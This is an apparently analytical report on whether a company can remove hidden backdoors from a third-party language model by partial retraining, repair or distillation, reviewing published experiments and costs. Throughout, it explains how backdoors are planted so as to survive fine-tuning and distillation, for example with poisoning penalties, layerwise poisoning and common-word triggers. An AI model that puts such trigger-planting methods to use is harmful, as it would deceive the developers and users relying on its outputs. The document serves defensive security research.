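The idea comes from transfer learning, which developers of image classifiers have used for years. *Regula Sub-rosa* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual procedure. A developer copies all but the last layer of a large public model, adds a new last layer for its own task, and trains only the top of the network on a modest number of its own images. Tutorials from Google and Facebook recommended training only the last layer. This works because the lower layers compute general features useful for many tasks, while the upper layers adapt them to one task. The security argument is that a backdoor produces abnormal answers,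 so one might expect it to sit near the top, where the network forms its answers and the developer replaces or retrains the layers.

The saving is smaller than it first appears. Frozen layers need no gradients, but they still have to read every token, which is about a third of the arithmetic of training. If the company freezes a share $f$ of the layers and trains on a share $s$ of the tokens in a full run, then

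$$\frac{\text{cost of partial retraining}}{\text{cost of full pretraining}} \approx s\left(1-\tfrac{2}{3}f\right).$$

With the same number of tokens, keeping a quarter of the layers would cut Ai2's \$2 million pretraining cost for Olmo 3 32B to \$1.7 million, and keeping half would cut it to \$1.3 million. Any larger saving would have to come from training on less text, which might be enough if the new layers learn faster on top of good features. If half the text were enough, keeping half the layers would cost about \$670,000. The company would have to experiment to find out how much text it needs.

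### Why clean training can leave the backdoor working

The network computes $h(\varphi(x))$, where $\varphi$ is the part that the company keeps and $h$ is the part that it replaces. Suppose the attacker has trained $\varphi$ to map every input with the trigger close to a single point $c$, whatever else the input contains. The new $h$ must give some answer at $c$, and every triggered input gets that answer.

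The attacker can choose which answer it will be without knowing anything about the new $h$. They pick an ordinary input $x^*$ whose correct answer is the one they want, and place $c$ at $\varphi(x^*)$. The company's own training then teaches $h$ to give that answer there. If a triggered input $x'$ lands within a distance $\varepsilon$ of $\varphi(x^*)$, and $h$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, then

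$$|h(\varphi(x'))-h(\varphi(x^*))|\le L\varepsilon.$$

To tell the two inputs apart, $h$ would have to change very steeply around $c$, and nothing in the clean data trains it to do so.

A small example shows this happening. Suppose a classifier labels pieces of payment code as safe or unsafe, and $\varphi$ reduces each piece to two numbers. Safe code comes out as $(2,0)$ and unsafe code as $(-2,0)$. The attacker has also made $\varphi$ output $(2,0)$ for any code that contains a particular comment. The company discards the old top layer and trains a new one,

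$$h(z_1,z_2)=w_1z_1+w_2z_2+b,$$

in which a positive result means "safe". To label the clean examples correctly, the new layer needs $2w_1+b>0$ and $-2w_1+b<0$. The first condition also guarantees that it approves unsafe code with the comment. Every new layer that does its job on clean code therefore completes the backdoor.

Now suppose the attacker was careless and put $c$ at $(0,3)$, where no clean code lands. The second number is zero for every clean example, so the gradient for $w_2$ is zero and training never changes $w_2$. The answer at $c$ is $3w_2+b$. With equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples, $b$ stays close to zero, so the answer depends mostly on $w_2$'s random starting value. The attacker has about an even chance of getting the answer they want, and all triggered code still gets the same answer.

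Attacking a language model this way is harder, because the kept layers produce a long list of numbers for every token and have to preserve the rest of the request. But in principle they could make the new layers treat one kind of request as another. Vetted text may well include honest requests for insecure code, for example from someone preparing a security course. If $\varphi$ represented a triggered request from a payment programmer in the same way as a request for a deliberately flawed example, well-trained upper layers would write the flawed code. The attacker could only elicit behaviour that the new layers had learned for some legitimate purpose, but that is still a wide range.

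### Experiments with image classifiers

Yao and colleagues built such an attack and called it a latent backdoor. In one of their scenarios, the attacker wants a company's future face recognition system to mistake anyone wearing a certain sticker for one particular employee. The attacker starts with a public face recognition model and a few photos of the employee. They compute the sticker pattern that brings the model's intermediate numbers closest to those for the employee's photos, then train the lower layers until images with the sticker produce nearly the same numbers as the photos. Finally, they put back the original last layer, which has no entry for the employee. Tests of the published model don't find the backdoor because the model can't yet name the employee. The company activates the backdoor when it adds its employees and trains the upper layers.

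Yao and colleagues tested four tasks with networks of 4 to 16 layers and retrained only the last one or two layers. The attack success rate was 96.6% for handwritten digits and 100% for traffic signs, faces and irises. The attacker needed at most 50 pictures of the target. With a single picture, the average success rate ranged from 47% for digits to 92% for faces. Accuracy on clean pictures stayed about the same, except for faces, where it was 91.8% instead of 97.4%.

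Retraining more layers stopped the attack. When Yao and colleagues planted the backdoor at layer 14 of a 16-layer face model and let training change any layer before the 14th, the success rate fell to 0%. The attack worked much less well when they tried to plant the backdoor much lower, because the optimisation often failed to converge. A company that replaced the upper half of these networks would probably have removed the backdoors. But Yao and colleagues expect that an attacker with more data and computing power could plant backdoors in lower layers. They also point out that whoever publishes a model usually recommends which layers to freeze, so an attacker can recommend freezing the ones with the backdoor. A company that retrains for security should choose $k$ itself and not tell the developer.

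In these experiments, the attacker deliberately tampered with the lower layers. Min, Qin and colleagues (2023) showed in *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* that ordinary data poisoning can have the same effect. They put triggers on 1% or 0.5% of the pictures in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and trained a classifier on the poisoned set. They then tried to repair the classifier with clean pictures amounting to 2% of the original training data. The table gives averages over four kinds of attack.

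| Repair | Attack success rate | Accuracy on clean pictures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.9% | 94.7% |
| Freeze the lower layers, retrain the last | 90.9% | 94.4% |
| Retrain all layers from their existing weights | 74.4% | 92.6% |
| Replace the last layer with random weights, then train all layers | 52.6% | 93.6% |
| Replace the last layer with random weights, freeze it, train the layers below | 15.1% | 91.8% |

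Retraining the last layer on top of frozen ones did nothing against these attacks, although it had worked when the attacker poisoned 10% or more of the pictures. Min and colleagues looked at the features just below the last layer to find out why. With heavy poisoning, the triggered pictures formed their own group, so a retrained last layer could separate them from the attacker's target class, but with light poisoning they were mixed in with clean pictures of that class. In the terms used above, $c$ ended up among the examples with the wanted answer without the attacker having to put it there.

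The repair that worked best in the table changes the lower layers and holds the top fixed, which is the opposite of what the company has in mind. Min and colleagues' own method, feature shift tuning, starts with a random last layer and trains the whole network. It penalizes resemblance between the new last layer and the old one by adding $\alpha\langle w, w^{\text{ori}}\rangle$, the inner product of their weights. As the new last layer moves away from the old one, the features below have to change too. In a wider test of 19 combinations of attack and poisoning rate, this method reduced the average attack success rate from 87.8% to 0.5%, and accuracy on clean pictures fell by about one percentage point.

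These classifiers are far smaller than a language model, so the percentages may not carry over to one. They varied widely even between image datasets. Replacing the last layer and then training the whole network left an average attack success rate of 43.9% in the wider CIFAR-10 test, 67.0% on German traffic signs and 1.9% on Tiny-ImageNet, where Min and colleagues used a different kind of network.

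### Backdoors in the lower layers of language models

A backdoor can also survive when the user fine-tunes every layer. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, tested this on BERT, a 2018 Google language model far smaller than today's. Their attacker publishes poisoned weights, and a victim fine-tunes all of them on clean data for a task such as recognising whether a film review is positive. The triggers are rare letter combinations such as "cf" and "bb". These hardly ever appear in clean text, so fine-tuning hardly changes how the model represents them.

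Two tricks made the backdoor more durable. Kurita and colleagues gave each trigger word a starting representation copied from the average of ten words, such as "great" and "amazing", that the model associates with the wanted answer. They also trained the backdoor with a penalty that applies whenever the victim's fine-tuning would push the weights in the opposite direction:

$$\mathcal{L}_P(\theta)+\lambda\max\big(0,\,-\nabla\mathcal{L}_P(\theta)^{T}\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_{FT}(\theta)\big).$$

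Here $\mathcal{L}_P$ measures how badly the backdoor works, $\mathcal{L}_{FT}$ is the loss that the victim will minimise, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The attacker doesn't need the victim's data, because a similar public data set gives a good enough estimate of the gradient of $\mathcal{L}_{FT}$.

With standard settings, the finished classifier labeled 100% of negative reviews containing a trigger as positive. The attack also worked when the triggers were the names of five technology companies. A higher learning rate and smaller batches reduced the success rate to between 50% and 63%. Kurita and colleagues therefore suggest fine-tuning with a learning rate close to the point where training breaks down, which takes little extra work but only partly protects against the attack.

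Li, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning*, looked for a way around even that defence. They observed that fine-tuning changes BERT's top layers a good deal and its first few very little. Earlier attacks computed the poisoning loss only from the top layer's output, which left the backdoor mostly where fine-tuning would erase it. Li and colleagues computed it from every layer's output, so that the first layers also learned to respond to the trigger. After fine-tuning at five times Kurita and colleagues' standard learning rate, the attack still worked on 56.5% of short film reviews, compared with 12.0% for a simple poisoning attack and 18.0% for Kurita and colleagues' penalty method without the copied representations. A clean model mislabelled 8.9% of the reviews.

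Li and colleagues then checked the layers one at a time and found that the backdoor remained strong in the first layers and had weakened only in the top ones. A company that kept the lower layers of this network and replaced the upper ones would therefore keep the layers where the backdoor was still strong and discard those that fine-tuning had largely cleaned. On reviews averaging 230 words, however, one trigger succeeded only 15% of the time, and ten triggers were needed to reach 56%. The researchers also fine-tuned the upper layers from their existing weights rather than replacing them with random ones, so the experiment shows that the signal remains in the lower layers, but not how readily new upper layers would pick it up.

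### Where backdoors sit in larger models

Studies of larger language models give no reason to expect backdoors to stay in the upper layers. Each layer contains attention heads, parallel units that pass information between tokens. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) reports that disabling a single head in a layer on which the backdoor relied heavily lowered the attack success rate by between 38.2% and 60.2%. In one model this critical layer was the 18th, but after the researchers planted further backdoors in the same model, it was the 4th. An attacker can therefore influence where the backdoor sits, and a company that keeps any useful part of the network would keep layer 4.

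A backdoor may also have no parts of its own for the company to replace. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) examines models with 1, 8 and 24 billion weights that had learned during pretraining to switch to another language after a trigger. Depending on the model, about three to six of the ten attention heads most involved in processing the trigger were also among the ten most involved in choosing the output language. Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the trigger uses the model's existing language components and does not create new ones. If the same is true of insecure code, the company can't remove the components the backdoor uses without also removing much of what makes the model useful.

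Repairs aimed at one backdoor can be very accurate, but only if the user knows something about the trigger. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) represents a backdoor as a single direction in the model's internal numbers and edits each layer's weights to remove it, without any training. In tests on six attacks, this completely removed a code injection backdoor. A simpler version of the edit also weakened the model's refusals of harmful requests, because the backdoor's direction overlaps with the one for refusals. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) covers models that fill in masked text instead of writing from left to right. Its method first identifies the trigger, then trains the model to answer prompts containing the trigger the way a frozen copy answers the same prompts without it. A company that knew the trigger could make such a repair for much less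 than partial retraining would cost, but the company considering the 32-billion-parameter model doesn't know it.

Without that knowledge, the company can improve its odds only by keeping fewer layers, which loses most of the saving. Even keeping only the first quarter of the layers would include the ones that Li and colleagues poisoned, and unfreezing them afterwards would probably help only a little. Partial retraining makes sense mainly for a company that suspects a simple kind of tampering and needs far less text to train the new layers than to train the whole model.

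### Repairing every layer at once

Other repairs start from the third-party weights but change them throughout the network, using a second model as a guide. *Neural Attention Distillation* (2021) is an early version for image classifiers. The user makes the guide by fine-tuning a copy of the suspect network on a few clean pictures, then trains the suspect network so that its intermediate layers respond most strongly to the same parts of each picture as the guide's do. In *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2022) found that this left a noticeable attack success rate and lowered accuracy. Their version also matches how the layers' attention patterns relate to one another, and they report that it reduced the success rate by up to 94.85% more. Both methods make the guide from the suspect network, so a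 backdoor that survives the first fine-tuning could remain in it.

W2SDefense avoids this by using a small model that the user trusts. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks for LLMs with Weak-to-Strong Knowledge Distillation*, fine-tune a small language model on clean data. They then train the large poisoned model to match the small one's internal features, while changing only a few added weights. The 2024 preprint of the same work gives results for three models, LLaMA3, Vicuna and Qwen2.5, on sorting news articles by topic:

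| Trigger | Attack success after ordinary fine-tuning | After W2SDefense |
|---|---|---|
| A rare word | 84% to 99% | 7% to 9% |
| A whole sentence | 91% to 99% | 8% to 33% |
| An unusual sentence structure | 78% to 95% | 16% to 47% |

Accuracy on clean articles fell by at most about three percentage points. A company could afford a trustworthy small model, since Luo and colleagues trained one with two billion weights for under \$7,000. But a weak model can teach a strong one to sort news articles into four topics much more easily than it can teach it to write secure payment code. In the worst case, sentence-structure triggers still worked on nearly half of the articles, which is too often for a payment system.

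Changing a model's outputs may also leave the unwanted behaviour in its weights. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 100 million weights on English and Korean, and a clean model on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the clean model's outputs in both languages until their outputs were almost indistinguishable. When they fine-tuned both on Korean text, the bilingual model recovered its Korean much faster than the clean model learned it. A model trained from random weights to copy the same outputs had no such advantage, so the starting weights mattered more than how closely the outputs matched.

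Their method, UNDO, therefore damages the weights before repairing them. It has three steps:

1. Suppress the unwanted ability with ordinary fine-tuning, and keep the result as the teacher.
2. Make a copy of the teacher and mix random noise into every weight.
3. Train the damaged copy to match the teacher's outputs on ordinary text until it works well again.

The formula for the second step is

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}}+\alpha\beta N,$$

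where $N$ is a set of random weights of the size normally used to start training. With $\alpha=0$ the copy is undamaged. With $\alpha=\beta=1$ nothing of the original remains, and the repair amounts to training a new model on the teacher's outputs. Values in between let the user trade computing time against removal.

Lee and colleagues measured removal by how slowly the repaired model relearned the ability, on a scale from a model in which the ability was only suppressed to one trained from scratch without the unwanted data. For Korean, removal rose roughly in proportion to the computing used, and even $\alpha=0.2$ made a noticeable difference. For multiplication and division, a noticeable difference took at least $\alpha=0.55$. At the strongest settings, the method matched training from scratch on filtered data while using 60% to 80% of the computing. At that rate, treating a 32-billion-parameter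 model would cost about \$1.2 million to \$1.6 million.

Lee and colleagues also used the method to remove weapons-related knowledge from Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion weights. They set $\alpha=0.25$ and trained the damaged copy on only 0.015% as much text as the model's original pretraining used. The model became more resistant to relearning, but scored 4.88% lower on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge. Overall, the method did about as well as several alternatives that need less compute. They think the copy needed more training.

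Adding noise to every weight has a clear advantage over partial retraining, because an attacker can't hide the backdoor in layers that the company leaves alone. But Lee and colleagues removed abilities they could name, using examples of what to suppress, and they didn't test backdoors. The company has no examples of triggered behaviour, so it would have to skip the suppression step and rely on the noise to destroy the backdoor. This seems plausible, because the clean text used in the repair never contains the trigger, so it wouldn't train the copy to respond to it again. But it is still a guess, and nobody knows how much noise a backdoor in a 32-billion-parameter model can withstand.

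### Removal without detection

The repairs described so far have been tested but carry no guarantee. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, prove that a user can sometimes remove a backdoor with certainty or near certainty, even if it is undetectable in the sense of the 2022 theorems. They compare this to washing one's hands, which removes invisible germs and does no harm if there are none.

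By their definition, a cleaned model is secure if it comes out essentially the same whichever accurate model the attacker supplied. Training from scratch meets this standard because it doesn't use the attacker's model. Partial retraining doesn't meet it in general, because the attacker chose the layers that the company keeps.

The basic technique is older than modern machine learning. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits, but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To add 27 and 15 safely, the user picks a random number, say 40, and asks the program for three results: 27 + 40 = 67, 15 − 40 = 75 (modulo 100), and 67 + 75 = 42 (modulo 100). Each result has a 15% chance of being wrong, so all three are right at least 55% of the time. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, even though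 the user never finds out which inputs give wrong answers.

Goldwasser and colleagues adapt this to models whose correct answers are close to a linear function of their inputs. To get an answer for an input $x^*$ that the attacker may have corrupted, the user picks two random points on a straight line with $x^*$, asks the model about those, and extrapolates from its answers to $x^*$. Each point, taken alone, is spread evenly over all possible inputs. The attacker can have corrupted only a small share of those inputs, or the model would fail an ordinary accuracy test. The user repeats the process and takes the median of the results. The number of questions doesn't grow with the number of input variables $n$, whereas training a new linear model takes at least on the order of $n$ examples. However, small errors in the model's answers grow roughly in proportion to $n$. A refined version reduces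 this growth if the noise in the true answers is harmless.

They also give a method that produces a whole clean model. It applies when the inputs are made of plus and minus ones and the correct answers depend mainly on a few combinations of them, as in shallow decision trees. The user queries the suspect model only to learn which combinations matter, then estimates their weights from fresh examples. Any sufficiently accurate model reveals the same important combinations, so a backdoor in the suspect model cannot affect the new one.

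These methods don't need the model's weights, and they assume nothing about the attacker's model beyond average accuracy, which the user can check. But they require the correct answers to follow one of these simple patterns and the inputs to be spread evenly over a known range. Goldwasser and colleagues say they know of no general description of the problems for which secure removal is possible, and call their results preliminary evidence that such techniques could one day work on real models. The 32-billion-parameter model is well outside these conditions. The right next token is not close to a linear function or a shallow decision tree of the preceding text, and programmers' requests are far from an even sample of all possible strings.

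## Distilling the third-party model into a clean one

A company that repairs a third-party model starts from that model's weights, so part of a backdoor may remain in them. In distillation, the company instead trains a separate model, the student, to imitate the outputs of the third-party model, the teacher, on vetted text. It then discards the teacher and uses the student. Because the student doesn't reuse the teacher's weights, any hidden behaviour in the teacher can reach it only through the teacher's outputs. Developers already use distillation to make cheaper models, as DeepSeek did when it used R1 to train smaller Qwen and Llama models.

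### How logit distillation works

In text distillation, the student trains only on text that the teacher generated. In logit distillation, it trains on the probability that the teacher assigns to every possible next token. The buyer of an open-weight model can use either method, because the buyer runs the model.

A language model first computes a raw score, or logit, $z_i$ for each token $i$ in its vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities:

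$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

The temperature $\tau$ is normally 1. A higher value makes the probabilities more even, so unlikely tokens count for more. Wang and Zhao (2025), in *BackWeak*, give the usual training loss, which for a single token is

$$\mathcal{L}=(1-\alpha)\,(-\ln p^{S}_{\text{next}})+\alpha\,\tau^2\sum_i p_i^{T}\ln\frac{p_i^{T}}{p_i^{S}}.$$

The first term is the ordinary pretraining loss, always computed at $\tau=1$, which is small when the student $S$ gives a high probability to the actual next token. The second term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the student's probabilities equal those of the teacher $T$ and grows as they move apart. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much the teacher counts. The factor $\tau^2$ keeps the gradients about the same size when the temperature changes.

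Suppose a program has reached the setting that decides whether to check a server's security certificate, and only three tokens are possible.

| Next token | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| True | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| False | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| None | 0.02 | 0.10 |

At $\tau=1$ the divergence is

$$0.90\ln\tfrac{0.90}{0.60}+0.08\ln\tfrac{0.08}{0.30}+0.02\ln\tfrac{0.02}{0.10}\approx 0.23.$$

The gradient of the loss with respect to each of the student's logits is the student's probability minus the teacher's, or −0.30, +0.22 and +0.08. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so the student's logit for "True" rises and the other two fall. At $\tau=2$ the teacher's probabilities would be 0.69, 0.21 and 0.10, and the student would learn more about the two unlikely tokens. In text distillation, the teacher would write one of the three tokens, usually "True", and the student would learn to predict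 it.

Logit distillation isn't cheap for a large student. Training a fresh 32-billion-parameter student on as much text as Ai2 used to pretrain Olmo 3 32B would cost the company about \$2 million. Running the teacher on all 5.5 trillion tokens would add about \$520,000. Distillation saves money over ordinary pretraining only if the student needs less than about four-fifths of the text. It may well need less, because a full set of probabilities contains more information than a single token.

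### Why a backdoor was expected to disappear

If the third-party model writes insecure code only when it sees a rare trigger, and the company's vetted prompts don't contain that trigger, the model will write ordinary code throughout the distillation and the student will learn to do the same. The loss won't depend on how the student responds to the trigger.

Early evidence supported this. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025), De Muri, Vero and colleagues used six backdoored Llama 2 models from earlier research. Each backdoor was meant to make the model answer harmful requests that it would normally refuse. They distilled each model into a clean Llama 2 model by matching logits on Alpaca, a public set of instructions, then counted harmful answers to 300 harmful requests.

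| Trigger | Teacher, with trigger | Student, with trigger | Student, without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rare word | 23.3% | 0.7% | 3.0% |
| Any one of several words | 10.3% | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| Several words together | 36.7% | 3.7% | 4.3% |
| "Current year: 2024" | 21.0% | 5.7% | 3.7% |
| A request that discusses OpenAI | 19.3% | 5.0% | 2.0% |
| "SUDO" at the end of the prompt | 93.3% | 2.0% | 1.3% |

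No student answered more than 5.7% of the triggered requests, and the triggers raised the students' answer rates by at most three percentage points. De Muri and colleagues found that almost none of the Alpaca instructions contained the trigger words.

Five of the six teachers in the table had weak backdoors before distillation, so the results are less reassuring than they look. The sixth, the "SUDO" model, also gave harmful answers to 12.7% of requests without the trigger, so a careful buyer might have rejected it.

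Image classifiers gave the same result with much stronger teachers. In *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested four older attacks that add an artificial pattern to a picture. The patterns worked at least 96% of the time on the teachers, but less than 1% of the time on students distilled with clean pictures.

### Backdoors that survived

An attacker who expects people to distil the model can build a trigger from words that appear in ordinary prompts. De Muri and colleagues built teachers whose trigger was a set of three words that each appeared often in the kinds of prompts people use for distillation, but rarely appeared together. The teachers therefore behaved normally on almost all of those prompts, but gave harmful answers about 99% of the time when all three words were present.

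The researchers distilled these teachers, versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, into a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion. The highest attack success rate in their tests with several prompt sets was 59.9%, which was not typical. It came from a student trained on ShareGPT, a collection of real chatbot conversations, when the attacker had prepared for ShareGPT and two other prompt sets. Students of the same teacher reached 36.9% with programming instructions and 16.9% with Alpaca. When the attacker had prepared for Alpaca alone, the rates were 23.9% with Alpaca and below 10% with the other two. A student of a clean teacher answered about 10% of the harmful requests without any trigger.

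De Muri and colleagues got clearer results with a second behaviour, in which the trigger made the teacher answer in French. Clean models essentially never do this when asked in English. When the attacker targeted Alpaca and the company also chose it for distillation, the student answered 62.8% of triggered prompts in French, and 1.9% of the others.

In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) compared logit distillation with text distillation. They trained teachers to refuse any request that contained a trigger, and the teachers did so at least 98.5% of the time. They then distilled each teacher on 3,000 general-knowledge questions unrelated to refusal. The table shows how often the students refused triggered requests.

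| Student | Before distillation | Text, common-word trigger | Logits, common-word trigger | Logits, nonsense-word trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4B | 1.5% | 1.5% | 85.5% | 41.5% |
| Gemma-2B | 1.5% | 0.0% | 56.5% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0% | 3.0% | 69.0% | 16.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 19.0% | 11.0% |

The "before" column is for the common-word trigger. Across all four triggers, the text students refused 1.7% of triggered requests on average, slightly less than the 2.2% for models that had not been distilled. None exceeded 5.5%. The logit students trained on the same questions but were far more likely to refuse.

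The last column conflicts with De Muri and colleagues' first experiment, in which the same nonsense word hardly transferred. Two random five-digit numbers also worked as triggers on 44% and 46% of requests to the larger Gemma student. Mansurov and colleagues don't explain the disagreement. One likely reason is that their teachers' backdoors worked almost every time, while De Muri and colleagues' nonsense-word teacher gave a harmful answer only 23% of the time. Refusing may also be easier to pass on than answering harmful requests, because the student's safety training already makes it refuse some things. In any case, a company can't count on logit distillation to remove rare triggers.

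Mansurov and colleagues ran most of their tests only once, with small models, so the exact percentages could change with another random seed. But the gap between text and logits is probably too large and consistent to be due to chance.

They also found that the students hardly ever repeated the teacher's refusal word for word. The teachers had learned one fixed sentence, and a search for it found no matches in the students' answers, even where another language model judged 85.5% of them to be refusals. A company that knew exactly what the third-party model did when triggered could still miss the same behaviour in the student if it searched for the same words.

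### How the hidden behaviour gets through

The student learns from the teacher's probabilities on clean prompts, and a backdoor can alter these slightly without changing the answer. Suppose a clean teacher gives the "False" token in the certificate example a probability of 0.08, and a backdoored one raises it to 0.11 whenever the prompt contains one word of a three-word trigger. "True" remains by far the most likely token, so someone reading the teacher's answers would not notice the change. In logit distillation, however, the student is trained to match the 0.11.

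Small effects of this kind can add up. Suppose the teacher refuses 1% of ordinary requests (odds of 1 to 99), and each of three trigger words multiplies the odds of a refusal by five. The teacher then refuses about 5% of requests that contain one of the words (odds of 5 to 99). If the student learns the effect of each word separately and combines them, it refuses 56% of requests that contain all three (odds of 125 to 99), even if it never saw the three words together.

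These numbers are invented, but De Muri and colleagues found a similar pattern. They removed every Alpaca prompt that contained a trigger word, then put such prompts back in stages. The backdoor transferred more strongly as they put more back. Most of the effect came from prompts with exactly one trigger word, probably because there were so many of them.

The amount of training also affects how much of the backdoor transfers. With one form of fine-tuning, De Muri and colleagues' student models gave harmful answers to 13.3% of triggered requests after one pass through the prompts and 30.3% after four. Larger adjustments to the weights raised the rate to 78.9%, but also reduced the student's score on the MMLU knowledge test from 60% to 38%. A student that copies its teacher more thoroughly may copy more of the backdoor, which is a problem if the student is meant to be as good as the teacher.

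Text distillation weakens the signal because the student sees only one token sampled from each set of probabilities. Telling a probability of 0.08 from one of 0.11 with any confidence takes roughly 400 samples from similar situations. The student models in Mansurov et al. saw 3,000 answers in total, so sampling noise mostly hid small shifts. Text isn't necessarily safe in larger quantities, because a student trained on millions of answers would have many more chances to pick up a faint pattern.

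### What the image experiments add

Researchers have studied this problem for longer in image classifiers. The anti-distillation backdoor, published in 2021, was the first attack designed to survive distillation. Its designers simulated a student while they trained the teacher. *Taught Well Learned Ill* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) went further with SCAR, an attack that leaves the backdoor dormant in the teacher. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the trigger changed the teacher's answer only 1.5% of the time. After distillation on clean pictures, it worked in the student on 77% to 99.9% of pictures, depending on the student and the method. On a harder set with 50 kinds of object, the range was 53% to 92%. Chen and colleagues ran two published detection methods on the teachers, and neither found the backdoor.

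If the same thing is possible in a language model, a company can't make distillation safe by testing the third-party model first. It would have to test the student, as Chen and colleagues recommend.

Wang and Zhao doubt that these attacks plant much of a backdoor. They rebuilt the 2021 attack and applied its trigger to clean classifiers. On CIFAR-10, it fooled them 85% to 97% of the time. They also built a simplified version of SCAR. It succeeded on more than half of the pictures only when the trigger already raised a clean teacher's probability of the attacker's answer by about 88 percentage points. They conclude that such triggers exploit a weakness that ordinary classifiers share, and that SCAR mainly teaches the teacher to resist them, a resistance the student doesn't inherit. They didn't run the original SCAR, though, so their evidence for this explanation is indirect. Training from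 scratch on vetted data wouldn't protect a company from such a trigger either, because the trigger works on models nobody has tampered with.

Wang and Zhao's own attack, BackWeak, avoids this problem. Its faint pattern fooled clean CIFAR-10 classifiers less than 5% of the time, but after they slightly altered the teacher, it fooled students 61% to 99.9% of the time. They suggest that small alterations keep the backdoor entangled with the ordinary task, so the teacher's outputs on clean images carry traces of it.

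Lee and colleagues used features that many ordinary pictures already share as the trigger, instead of an artificial pattern, and mislabelled pictures with those features in the teacher's training data. The clean pictures used for distillation therefore often contained the trigger, and the student learned the false association from the teacher's outputs. The attack still succeeded 95% to 99% of the time in the students, and 85% to 96% of the time in students with quite different network architectures from the teacher's.

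They examined the networks' internal channels, each of which responds to a particular visual feature, to see why older attacks had failed. The channels behind the older backdoors were mostly inactive on clean pictures, so a student had little chance to learn from them. Clean pictures activated the channels behind the surviving backdoors much more.

### A student that starts from random weights

None of the language-model experiments tested what a company would most like to know, which is whether a backdoor transfers when the student can't already perform the backdoored behavior. De Muri and colleagues used finished assistants from Meta, Alibaba or Mistral as students, and Mansurov and colleagues used pretrained Qwen and Gemma models. Every student could write fluent English and refuse requests before distillation, so the backdoor only had to connect a trigger to something the student could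 already do.

Many of the students were also closely related to their teachers. In Mansurov and colleagues' same-size tests, the student started from the same weights that the attacker had fine-tuned to make the teacher. These students inherited more of the backdoor than the smaller ones, 85.5% against 56.5% for Gemma and 69.0% against 19.0% for Qwen. The shared starting weights may explain this, but the same-size students were also larger, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. Research on subliminal learning, in which traits pass from teacher to student through unrelated data, suggests that shared starting weights matter.

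In the one comparison available, using a student from a different model family than the teacher didn't protect the student. De Muri and colleagues distilled a backdoored Llama 2 model into a Mistral model, which answered 68.6% of triggered prompts in French, compared with 62.8% for a Llama 2 student of the same teacher. On harmful requests, the Mistral student gave harmful answers 21.1% of the time without the trigger and 20.7% with it, so the trigger had no effect, but the student had become less safe in general.

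A student with random weights might inherit less of a backdoor, because it shares no internal structure with the teacher and has no existing behaviour for the trigger to switch on. It might also inherit more, because it would have to learn nearly everything from the teacher's probabilities, over a much longer training run. Mansurov and colleagues trained their students on at most about 1.5 million tokens of distillation text, while a full pretraining run like Olmo 3's uses more than three million times as many.

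Longer distillation also weakens the argument that the student is never trained on text containing the trigger. A few thousand vetted questions may well not contain "Current year: 2024", but trillions of tokens of web text would almost certainly contain it. If the teacher gave a high probability to insecure code after that line, the student would learn the backdoor directly, even from text with no insecure code in it. The same problem could arise in UNDO, whose repair step is also a distillation.

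The company therefore has no evidence to justify logit distillation from random weights as a security measure for the 32-billion-parameter model. If it starts from a pretrained student instead, it should choose one with no connection to the third-party developer. Olmo 3 32B would be a reasonable candidate if the company uses the base model, since the post-trained version learned from an Alibaba model's answers.

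### Prompts that the attacker can't predict

The attacks on language models depend on guessing roughly which prompts the user will choose. De Muri and colleagues think this is realistic because many people use the same few public prompt sets. When the attacker had prepared only for Alpaca and the user distilled on ShareGPT instead, the rate of French answers fell from 62.8% to 13.4%. It was 10.6% when the user distilled on mathematics problems.

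Private prompts don't solve the problem entirely, because people writing in the same language use many of the same words. The trigger prepared for Alpaca still produced French answers 50.2% of the time after distillation on programming instructions. Anyone who builds a model for programmers can guess that its users will write "return" and "function". Writing its own prompts from its payment work and keeping them secret would probably lower the company's risk, but by an unknown amount.

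Whoever distils the model could also use only prompts unrelated to the behaviour they fear. Lee and colleagues found that removing all pictures of the attacker's target class from the distillation set cut the attack success rate to zero. Other changes to the pictures hardly helped, and distilling on a different collection of photographs left the success rate at 100%.

Mansurov and colleagues ran a similar test, distilling on sequences of numbers instead of questions. The common-word trigger worked on only 2% to 9% of requests, even with logits. But the random-number triggers, which the researchers had chosen because they resembled the sequences, worked on 35% and 16% of requests to the larger Gemma student.

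Neither approach suits a payment system. The company can leave out pictures of cats if the attacker's target is cats, but it can't leave out insecure code in the same way, because insecure code consists of the same tokens as secure code. A student that learned no code from the teacher would avoid this backdoor, but it couldn't do the job.

### Several teachers

A company could also distil from several third-party models at once, assuming that different developers won't have planted the same backdoor. If a backdoor in one of seven teachers raises the probability of "False" from 0.08 to 0.11 and the other six stay at 0.08, the average rises only to about 0.084.

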